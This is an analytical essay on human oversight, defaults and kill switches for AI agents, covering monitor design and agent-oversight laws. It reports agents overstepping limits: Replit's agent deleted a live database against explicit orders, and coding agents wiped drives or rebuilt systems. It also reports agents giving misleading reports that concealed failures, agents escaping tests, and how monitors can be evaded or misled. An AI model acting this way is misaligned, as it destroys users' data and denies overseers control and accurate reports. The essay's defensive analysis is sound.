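An intruder can copy files or spread to other computers within minutes, and many attacks happen at night. If the agent has to ask before acting, the answer may come too late. Its most useful actions are often reversible. For example, it can disconnect a suspicious laptop from the network, and an employee can reconnect it in the morning.

Disconnecting one laptop does little harm, so the agent can do it on weak evidence. People should be free to reverse the decision, because they may know that the strange traffic comes from the accounts department running its yearly report.

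If an agent disconnects a hospital's patient records, staff can restore the connection, but they can't undo a wrong dose given while the records were unavailable. People can also judge better than the agent which services the hospital can do without. The agent should isolate individual computers and call someone before it does anything broader.

A lockout would let the agent refuse an order to stop from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. Like the driver steering into a lorry, the intruder is the source of the danger. But a lockout could also block an administrator who is trying to fix a false alarm, because the agent may be unable to tell the two apart. Requiring a second person to confirm the order by phone would stop most thieves while still letting the company turn off a faulty agent within a few minutes.

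Recognition is also harder here than in aviation because attackers can create false alarms on purpose, a problem Auto GCAS does not face with terrain. An attacker might imitate an intrusion so that the agent disconnects the company's own systems. The company should therefore limit how much the agent can disconnect without a person, however confident the agent is.

### An agent that makes payments

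A customer can often dispute a card payment, but money sent to a criminal by bank transfer may be impossible to recover within minutes of being sent. Most invoices aren't due for days or weeks, so the agent can usually wait for a person when it needs one.

An agent that pays invoices shouldn't often need a person, because software is good at matching invoices to orders and noticing duplicate payments. A company might let the agent pay regular suppliers up to a daily total, and require a person's approval for larger amounts and new bank accounts. That person can phone the supplier on a number the company already has, which is a better check than rereading the invoice.

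These triggers are reliable because they depend on recorded facts. The system can look up whether the company has paid an account before. An agent asked to judge whether an invoice "looks suspicious" will sometimes be wrong, and a criminal can write the invoice to look normal.

People can also be the weak point. A caller posing as the chief executive might persuade an employee to order an urgent transfer and override any warning from the agent. In such a case, it makes sense to weaken human input without blocking it. The agent could hold any large transfer to a new account for four hours and tell a second employee, who can release it sooner after phoning the real chief executive. If the order is genuine, the company loses a few hours at most. A permanent block would be harder to justify, because the agent doesn't know who made the call and the company may need to pay someone new.

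## What the agent does when nobody answers in time

A supervisor who has only a few seconds to stop an agent will usually miss the chance. The agent then takes its default action, which is whatever it does when no human answers in time. Suppose an agent asks at two in the morning whether it may merge two customer databases, and its supervisor is asleep. It could merge them when the time runs out or leave them alone until someone replies. Whoever set up the agent chose between these, perhaps without realising it, and on most nights that choice will affect the outcome more than how well the stop button works.

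### The off-switch game with a deadline

In the off-switch game, an agent proposes an action and a human supervisor always answers. To illustrate what a deadline changes, we can extend the game so that the supervisor has only a 10% chance of answering in time. As before, the action is worth −2 on average if nobody checks it, and 6 if the supervisor, who always judges correctly, decides whether it goes ahead.

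If the agent proceeds when it gets no answer, the arrangement is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2. If it holds (does nothing), the arrangement is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6. The table shows how the difference shrinks as answers become more likely.

| Chance of an answer in time | Value if the agent proceeds by default | Value if it holds by default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
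| 50% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

If the supervisor has a 10% chance of answering in time, changing the agent's default gains 1.8. If the agent still proceeded by default, a better alarm or a faster button would have to raise that chance to 32.5% to gain as much. The default makes little difference when the supervisor nearly always answers.

Holding can also do harm. If that harm is *C* whenever nobody answers, holding by default is worth 0.6 − 0.9*C*, which is better than proceeding only while *C* is below 2. This threshold doesn't depend on the chance of an answer, because both defaults apply only when nobody answers.

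If *C* is between about 0.67 and 2, holding is the better default but is still worth less than zero, so the company would do better not to give the agent the task unless someone is on duty.

Proceeding is often the right default for routine work. If the action were harmful only 10% of the time, proceeding would be worth 7.2 and holding 0.9. If a harmless action gains 10, a harmful one loses 20 and waiting loses nothing, proceeding is better whenever the chance of harm is below a third. If a harmful action lost 2,000 instead, proceeding would be better only when the chance of harm was below 0.5%.

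These results depend on knowing how likely harm is, and a faulty agent may be badly wrong about that. Setting the default by type of action, such as "hold before deleting anything permanently", is therefore safer than letting the agent estimate the risk each time. The default may also change how people behave. Someone whose work is stuck has reason to answer quickly but, after enough interruptions, also to turn the requests off.

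### When waiting is safe and when it isn't

An agent should wait for an answer before deleting an old database or paying an invoice due next month, because the delay does almost no harm. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly recommends that if the reviewer doesn't respond within a set time, the system should try a second reviewer or a manager, or fall back on something safe, typically blocking the operation. AWS also warns against having no time limit, since the agent can then stall indefinitely without anyone noticing.

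Even when waiting is safe, it takes some engineering. On one of AWS's services for running agents, if an agent waits in a way that stops it from responding to health checks, the service ends its session after 15 minutes. The company should therefore save the proposed action outside the agent, so that the supervisor can still approve it in the morning.

Other agents can't stop safely. Suppose an agent that heats a greenhouse asks on a frosty night whether it may switch to a new heating system, and gets no reply. If it stops heating while it waits, the plants freeze. A better default is to keep the old system running at a fixed temperature, which wastes some gas but saves the plants.

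In the illustration, suppose holding causes a loss of 5 and this milder action causes a loss of 0.5. Holding is then worth 0.6 − 4.5 = −3.9, proceeding is still worth −1.2, and the milder action is worth 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. For an agent that can't wait, much of the designer's work is finding such an action and keeping the loss from it small.

The milder action should also work when the agent fails. An ordinary thermostat could keep the greenhouse warm even if the agent had crashed or badly misread the weather.

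### Protection first, decisions later

Nuclear plants apply this idea to faults that develop too fast for operators to be expected to handle. *Early initiation of safety systems*, a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), cites the principle that safety systems should start automatically in fast-acting faults, typically those that take less than 30 minutes, and that "no human intervention should then be necessary" for them to do their job. ONR consulted on a new edition of its principles, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

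Pressing a button takes far less than thirty minutes, but operators facing a screen full of alarms have to work out what has failed before they can choose what to do, and a rushed guess can make things worse. At Three Mile Island, the backup pumps started automatically, and the operators then shut them off. So protection should start automatically, and operators also need enough information to avoid cancelling it by mistake.

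OpenAI's new procedure for alerts also uses a 30-minute period, but it lets the agent keep running for up to that long while staff check whether the alert is false. Under the nuclear principle, the protection would start immediately and people would then decide when to lift it. OpenAI's choice is easier to defend for alerts about slow, reversible problems than for an agent that could do serious damage within half an hour.

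A company can set its own time threshold for automatic safeguards by measuring how long its staff take to respond. If 95% of responses in drills take less than 20 minutes, the company needs automatic safeguards against any harmful action the agent could finish within 20 minutes.

False alarms also trigger the protection. If one shut down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a day, and electricity sold for $50 per megawatt-hour, the owner would lose $1.2 million in sales. With a software agent, a false alarm might delay a few refunds, so companies can usually trigger the protection first and check with a person afterward.

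Under Regulation 157, the rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, a car that needs the driver to take over normally gives them at least ten seconds to respond. If they don't, the car stops itself to limit the damage. According to the text that MarkLines reproduces, the car must also suspend whatever the driver was doing on its built-in screens as soon as it makes the request, which makes a response more likely.

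Some drivers in the British simulator experiment needed more than ten seconds, so not everyone will be able to take over within the time limit. The rule allows for that, whereas Boeing assumed that pilots would react to MCAS immediately. The rule's weakness is that stopping on a motorway can be dangerous, though it is usually better than driving on with nobody in control.

The car also has to drive properly during those ten seconds, in which it covers about 360 metres at 130 km/h. This kind of handover works when the system can recognise that it is about to reach its limits. An agent that has misunderstood its task won't ask for help, so something outside it has to start the countdown.

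Permission that expires is another way to make stopping the default. On many trains, the brakes come on if the driver stops pressing a handle or pedal. An agent's access to a payment system could similarly end every 30 minutes unless a supervisor renewed it. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company's bot that kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. If its permission had expired, the visits would have ended even though the stop commands weren't working. But people may start renewing permission out of habit, much as they approve requests without reading them.

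### Making the window longer

A delay before an action takes effect gives people more time to cancel it. Gmail, for example, can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses "send". In the illustration, if a delay raised the chance of an answer from 10% to 90%, the value of proceeding by default would rise from −1.2 to 5.2, almost as high as the value of holding by default.

A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending action. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who tricked a cryptocurrency trading agent into preparing to move funds. Nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 had left the wallet. When the transfer joined the queue, the system should have alerted the owner through a channel the attacker didn't control.

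Delays also add up. An agent that waits ten minutes before each of 20 steps will take more than three hours longer to finish. It is usually enough to delay the step that affects the outside world, such as sending the finished report, and let the agent draft and revise it at full speed.

Reversible deletion is often cheaper, because the agent doesn't have to wait. At two cents per gigabyte per month, keeping 80 gigabytes of deleted files for two days costs about 11 cents. However, the owner still has to notice the mistake in time. Railway's 48-hour limit is much better than immediate deletion, but if an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening, the limit expires on Sunday evening, before most people are back at work. A one-week limit would cover a weekend and a public holiday. The company also has to make sure that private data is eventually erased.

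Some actions remove what is needed to undo them. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an agent testing what it could do in a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. It couldn't restore the member's place when someone asked it to. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers can't add an undo afterwards, and that whether an action is reversible depends on what the agent has permission to do. For example, an agent that is allowed to move files to a trash folder but not to empty it can't easily make a permanent mistake.

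Spending limits cap the loss instead of delaying it. If an agent can spend $200 a day and goes wrong on Friday morning, it can lose at most $600 before someone checks on Monday. The bank or card company should enforce the limit, because an agent that misinterprets its task may also get the limit wrong.

But a spending limit doesn't stop mistakes that fall below it. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31. A $50 limit would have allowed the purchase, whereas an agent without access to his card could only have given him a list. Limits also block some large purchases that the user wants. A spending limit doesn't protect files or customers' privacy, so a company can also limit how many files an agent deletes or how many people it emails in a day.

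A trial run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud systems, can list its planned changes before making them. A supervisor who saw "delete 1 database, live, 4,000 users" would probably stop and think, but the same command would mean little to them if it identified the database only by a string of letters and digits.

The list should come from the system that would carry out the action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading reports of their own behaviour, some of which concealed failures. Trial runs also take time, and the live system may change before the real run. At the gym, the agent was testing on the live system, so its trial affected someone else.

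### Asking only before irreversible steps

In the earlier example, reading 500 requests carefully took nearly three hours. If only five of the actions were irreversible and the agent asked only about those, reading the requests carefully would take less than two minutes, which a supervisor could realistically manage.

AWS recommends a similar system based on risk. Reading data needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, sometimes from several people. A coding agent may change hundreds of files a day, so this system could still produce too many requests. If the project keeps every earlier version of its files, the agent has little reason to ask about each change.

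To get this saving, the system has to classify actions correctly. If it wrongly treats a harmful action as reversible, nobody will see that action, so the system should treat unrecognised actions as irreversible.

The few requests that remain should look different from ordinary messages. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. A request that fills the screen and lists what will be lost is more likely to make someone slow down than another small box with a "yes" button. AWS also wants reviewers to see the agent's reasoning, its data and the possible consequences, because a description of the action alone turns the review into a formality.

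Reviewers can also give standing approval, which lets the agent repeat an action without asking again. This makes sense for running the same tests every hour. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a particular command or resource, making it easy to revoke, and not allowing it for the riskiest actions. Standing approval for "all deletions", for example, would remove human oversight from the actions that most need it.

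Agent products in use in 2026 do different things when nobody answers. The table combines AWS's descriptions with what the makers of Kiro and Cursor have told the press and their users.

| Product | Means of human approval | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Asks before any action, unless the user has changed the setting | The action waits |
| Cursor | Can ask before every command | The command waits |
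| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Can ask for a yes or no before a chosen function | The company's own application has to handle it |
| AWS Step Functions | Can pause a task until someone approves it | The company sets a time limit and a fallback |

A company that builds agents with either of the two Amazon services has to design what the agent does by default when nobody answers. If it forgets to, it may find out what the agent does only in an emergency. Kiro and Cursor hold an action until the user answers, but only while the user leaves approval requests switched on.

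### Antigravity and the missing recycle bin

Antigravity, Google's coding agent, deleted a user's drive after approval and undo were no longer available. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that the user, a photographer in Greece who knew only a little about programming, wanted a program to sort his photos by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, but its command targeted the whole D: drive.

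The photographer had turned on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking, so the agent proceeded by default without waiting for him to answer. The command also bypassed the recycle bin, so he couldn't restore the files from there. He still had copies of most of them because he had already backed them up on another drive, a safeguard that didn't depend on the agent choosing the right command.

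He accepted some of the blame but thought Google shared it, because Antigravity had no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. This seems fair. Google advertised the product to hobbyists as well as professionals, and a hobbyist can't be expected to know which commands skip the recycle bin.

A user of Cursor described much the same failure in a forum post, *Agent wiped D*. The agent tried to delete some files it had downloaded, but the deletion failed because one of the programs was still running. It then tried a more forceful command with a mistake in its quotation marks, which changed the target from one folder to the entire drive. The command deleted about 80 gigabytes, leaving only the folders that other programs were using.

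The command was "rmdir /s /q". Microsoft explains that "/s" deletes a folder and everything inside it, and "/q" turns off the request for confirmation. By including "/q", the agent switched off an approval step, although that step would have been of little use if the agent could have answered the request itself.

A reply on Cursor's behalf called the mistake a known bug and recommended making the agent ask before every command. It also recommended a separate setting that protects files from deletion. That setting is probably the stronger safeguard, because it works even when the user doesn't read the command. Someone approving dozens of commands could miss a misplaced quotation mark, and the photographer might not have recognised it as an error.

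In *CRITICAL BUG*, another user reported that Antigravity had erased the main drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July 2026 without warning or asking for confirmation. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the problem may have continued after it was first publicized. The Register advises running such tools in a locked-down environment. An agent whose account can write only to one project folder can still ruin the project, but a mistyped command won't delete files stored elsewhere, such as the user's photographs.

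Users may also be unaware that an action can be undone. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, despite an explicit order to change nothing. The Register reports that the founder heard from the platform that the database could not be restored, but then restored it with a rollback. An agent may not have accurate information about what can be recovered, so after a deletion it is worth asking the company that stores the data what it still has.

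### Kiro and the two-person check

An agent can bypass an approval step that is still in place. In December 2025, engineers let Amazon's Kiro fix a problem in an AWS system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report described in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, whose permissions let the change go ahead without the usual second approval.

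Amazon disputes much of this account. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, meaning someone had set access permissions incorrectly, and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a person typing commands. It calls the event extremely limited. The interruption affected only a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. GeekWire reports that the two sides also disagree about a second incident, which an AWS spokesperson said happened elsewhere in Amazon.

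The accounts agree that the engineer's access was too broad, which is the most important point for approvals. Amazon is right that a person with that access could have made the same mistake. But an agent makes excess access more dangerous, because it may use permissions that the engineer had forgotten about or would have hesitated to use. Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but asking the engineer who started the task wouldn't have provided the missing second opinion.

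A company can prevent this by giving each agent its own account, with only the permissions its task needs. The approval system should also treat the agent and the person who started it as one party, so the second approval must come from someone else. For example, if Maria asks an agent to rebuild a server, neither Maria nor the agent should count as the second reviewer.

After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon's online shopping business went further in March 2026 and began requiring senior engineers to approve changes made with AI, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). An internal note had described a series of outages with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot at once.

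If senior engineers must approve every change and a proper review takes 15 minutes, a team that makes 40 changes a day with AI needs ten hours of their time every day. They will be tempted to skim, especially after a few months without problems. Requiring their approval only for changes that are hard to reverse would leave them more time for each one.

### Software that pauses the agent

People are often too slow to intervene, so a company can use a second program to monitor the agent and pause it. The monitor might use fixed rules, another AI model, or both.

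Whether a monitor checks each command before or after it runs matters as much as how fast it checks. A monitor that reads a log half a second after each command can stop an agent partway through sending hundreds of unwanted emails, but it would have been too late for the single command that deleted PocketOS's database. To prevent that, the monitor has to hold each command until it has finished checking. At half a second per check, 500 commands would take about four minutes longer. The company could reduce the delay by holding only commands that change something.

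False alarms limit how readily a monitor can pause the agent. In the earlier example, a monitor wrongly flagged about 200 of 10,000 daily tasks. If each pause took a person three minutes to resolve, restarting harmless work would take ten hours a day. But if only one task in 20 involved an irreversible step, and the monitor paused a flagged task only when it involved one, there would be about ten false pauses a day, which would take half an hour to resolve.

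Using two monitors can reduce either missed problems or false alarms, depending on how the company combines them. Suppose each catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| When the agent pauses | Harmful tasks caught | Harmless tasks paused |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor objects (only one in use) | 90% | 2% |
| Either of two monitors objects | 99% | 4% |
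| Both monitors object | 81% | 0.04% |

It makes sense to let either monitor pause a permanent deletion, because a missed problem there could do serious harm, but to require both to object before routine work is interrupted.

These figures are too optimistic if the monitors tend to miss the same tasks. Suppose each monitor still catches 90% of harmful tasks, but 5% of all harmful tasks get past both for the same reason. If the agent pauses when either monitor flags a task, about 5% of harmful tasks would then get through instead of 1%. This could easily happen if both monitors use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data. On Qantas flight 72, the backup computers repeated the original error because they had the same software and received the same false readings.

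An AI monitor can also share weaknesses with the agent it watches, so a malicious document that misleads the agent may mislead a monitor that reads it. AWS therefore advises against relying on a language model to judge a request's risk if the model sees the same untrusted material. It recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input that the rules check again.

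Fixed rules need other checks alongside them because they miss dangers that nobody thought to list. An AI monitor may recognise an unfamiliar problem, and a simple count of deleted files or money spent can catch one that both the rules and the monitor missed. The three checks are less likely to fail together because they depend on different information.

The company also needs to decide what the agent may do when the monitor is unavailable. If the monitor is down 0.1% of the time, the agent will run without it for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month unless the company has set a rule for outages. A sensible rule would let the agent keep reading files and drafting text but block anything irreversible. The company can test this by switching the monitor off during a drill and asking the agent to delete a dummy database.

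## What laws and proposed laws require

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires every AI agent to have a human override. Existing rules and proposals cover particular kinds of systems, and most don't specify how quickly a stop must take effect.

The table compares four laws, policies and proposals. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the EU considers high-risk, and Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US Congress, and California's recommendations are a plan for a future state law.

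| | Which systems | Who can stop them | What they can stop | How fast | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 14** | AI with listed high-risk uses, or in some regulated products | People chosen by the organisation using the system | The system, or a single result | No time given | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **Directive 3000.09** | US military weapons with autonomous functions | Commanders and operators | An attack by a supervised weapon | Before "unacceptable levels of damage" | No fine, but officials can refuse approval |
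| **AI Kill Switch Act** (bill) | Commercial AI that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | The company, which the government can order to act | One user's access, or the whole system | No time given | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating an emergency order |
| **California** (recommendations) | Large AI systems | The company, or the state if the company refuses | The whole model | Immediately, in an emergency | Not yet decided |

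### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who can borrow money and controlling the supply of water or electricity. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, and ignore or reverse its results. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

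A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing further harm. For a town's water pumps, this might mean running at a fixed rate instead of switching off.

The company that makes the system must build in the means of oversight or explain what its customers need to set up. The customer must then assign people with enough training and authority to oversee the system. If a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

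Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly the stop has to work, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A company could argue that a stop button is enough even if nobody can reach it in time. A regulator could reply that nobody can effectively oversee a system that does its damage within seconds, unless the system needs approval before acting or has an automatic safeguard. The regulator seems to have the better argument, because the article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy.

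No court has settled this, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone it, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts.

Green's criticism of human oversight policies partly applies to this article, which calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Someone who knows about the bias can still accept a plausible wrong answer.

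### Weapons that act before a person can decide

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before the military uses it.

The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. A weapon can qualify if an operator supervises it, it attacks equipment rather than people, and it protects an occupied base, ship or vehicle from "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, so many missiles arrive together that the defenders can't deal with them one at a time.

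If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, the crew has 50 seconds to respond. If ten such missiles arrive together, a person would have five seconds to decide about each, even if aiming and firing took no time. The crew can therefore switch the weapon on in advance and let it choose among the incoming missiles, while an operator watches and can stop it.

Acting without an answer is the sensible default here, because waiting could let a missile hit the ship. Most of the human judgement comes earlier, when the commander decides where and when to switch the weapon on and what it may attack. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop attacking or get further input from an operator.

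Supervision doesn't remove the danger. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew, who had little time to check, shot the jet down and killed both airmen. A supervisor can stop a weapon from firing again but usually can't call back a missile that is about to hit the wrong aircraft.

The directive is also easier to change than a law, because the department can rewrite it without Congress. A senior official can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

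### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, but only if the company offers the system to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

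If the revenue test applies to each model separately, a model released in February would have earned nothing the year before, so the bill wouldn't cover it until the following January at the earliest. A broader reading that counts all of a company's large AI systems together would avoid this delay. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

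DHS would have to require each covered company to keep the ability to:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The bill also lists milder measures much like those in a staged override, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work to a backup or an earlier version, but DHS would only have to consider requiring them. A press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), lists slowing among the abilities that companies would have to maintain, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the bill's text.

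DHS could issue an emergency order if it determined, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
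- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

DHS could issue an order only after an incident had happened, so a credible warning wouldn't be enough. But only one of the four kinds of incident requires any damage. If a model hid its actions from a monitor, for example, DHS could order a shutdown before anybody got hurt. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is especially broad and could include a coding agent that turned off a safety setting to finish a job faster, although DHS's response would have to be proportionate.

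The order could require a company to use any of the four abilities that companies have to maintain. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. The table shows the bill's time limits.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
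| Company carries out an emergency order | None |
| Company confirms to DHS that it has complied | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers that request | 5 days after the request |
| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |
| Company corrects a minor violation or technical defect without penalty | 30 days after discovering it |

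The bill gives the company a precise deadline for disputing a shutdown but none for completing it. One company might take ten minutes and another a day, and DHS would have to argue about whether the slower one had violated the order. A single limit would be hard to set, because cutting off one user is much simpler than withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on. DHS could set separate limits, such as a few minutes for suspending an account and an hour for stopping a whole model, and test them in drills.

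The allowance for technical defects could also weaken the main requirement. If a company discovered that its shutdown control didn't work and repaired it within 30 days, the defect wouldn't count as a violation under the bill. This encourages companies to look for faults, but a month is a long time to run a powerful system without a working shutdown control.

A company that only just meets the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, less than the maximum ordinary fine of $2 million a day. But DHS can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the threat of a fine can deter a company from delaying a shutdown but can't speed up one that is already late.

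The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office gives as a reason for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", whereas the break-in began in an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The exception arguably stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill might still not cover a model that nobody outside the company can use. The mismatch is understandable, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the break-in.

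### Other bills, California and Britain

In late November 2026, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it. His position is getting stronger. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber. They will hold the majority from January.

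Other recent proposals in Congress to require kill switches include a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a bill from Representative Thomas Kean Jr., according to Feldgoise and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as introduced, would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a revision that would let states keep stricter rules, but has not yet published the text of a revised bill.

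That choice could affect California. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, among other safety measures. He had vetoed a bill that included the idea in 2024, but changed his position amid public alarm over AI agents that had escaped their tests (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order gave the agencies until 16 November, but didn't itself require any company to install a switch.

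The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

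A demonstration would be a useful addition to the federal bill, which requires companies to be able to carry out a shutdown but makes DHS check this only after an emergency order. It could also show how long a shutdown takes. These are only proposals for now. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

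The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in his title continues "created in the US", which suggests the government's objection was that Britain could turn off systems at home and still face the dangers of systems built abroad.

This is a reasonable objection to relying on a British switch, but a weaker reason not to have one, because a switch could still stop a faulty system running in a British data centre. British companies can also block an American agent from their own computers, wherever the model runs.

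### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Supporters of the federal bill say that nothing currently guarantees that companies can stop their most powerful systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that the bill would also help business, because companies that can stop their agents will be able to sell them for more demanding work. These are good arguments for having a switch, but they are of little help in deciding who should control it.

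The case for giving the government clear legal authority rests partly on the order of 12 June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". According to Lawfare, the department hadn't published its legal basis but probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, immediately and without public consultation.

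*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode showed the government has enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent standard for using it. If he is right, the bill could limit the government as well as empower it, because it names the incidents that justify an order and provides for a report to Congress and review by a court. But it doesn't remove the export powers, so an official who couldn't meet the bill's conditions might use those instead.

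Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill partly addresses these questions by having DHS give the order and the company carry it out, but only after a covered incident. However, the term "loss-of-control scenario" is so broad that DHS would largely decide when an order is justified.

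DW points out that the government would still depend on private companies to cooperate. DHS would have no switch of its own, so an intruder there couldn't turn off every large AI system in the country. But a company could delay an order or carry it out badly. The switch also couldn't stop copies of a model that other people had downloaded and were running on their own computers.

An opinion article, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), makes a stronger objection. A shutdown could cause serious harm if, for example, emergency services depended on the model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It would be safer to require the same check before each emergency order, unless waiting would clearly do more damage.

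A government might also misuse the power against a company it dislikes. This is plausible, given an attempt earlier in 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare describes as legally dubious. Under the bill, a request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order, and the department that issued the order would have five days to answer. A company that used the full 48 hours allowed for applying could lose a week of business before getting a reply, worth nearly $10 million at the bill's revenue threshold. The company could probably go to court sooner, as the bill doesn't seem to require it to wait.

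But a company left to decide alone has reasons not to stop its own product. It would lose money, and its staff may be reluctant to interrupt a test they have spent months preparing. DHS would be more independent, but it would usually know less and find out later. The best arrangement is probably for the company to act first, under rules that specify who may stop the system, and for the government to step in if the company refuses. California's recommendations come closer to this than the federal bill, which lets DHS issue an order even if the company is already dealing with the incident.

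### Nine seconds or two weeks

At PocketOS, the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. The federal bill would not have helped. The damage was probably far below $100 million, and even if DHS had treated the deletion as a loss-of-control scenario and issued an order within an hour, that would have been 400 times as long as the deletion took. Anthropic's ability to stop its model wouldn't have helped much either, because a person or a monitoring system would first have had to recognise the delete command as dangerous. California's power to order an immediate shutdown has the same limitation, since officials would need to know about the emergency and the company would have to refuse to act.

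Article 14 generally doesn't cover coding agents, because writing software isn't one of the high-risk uses it applies to. If it had covered them, the duty to let people reverse a system's results would have helped PocketOS more than the stop button.

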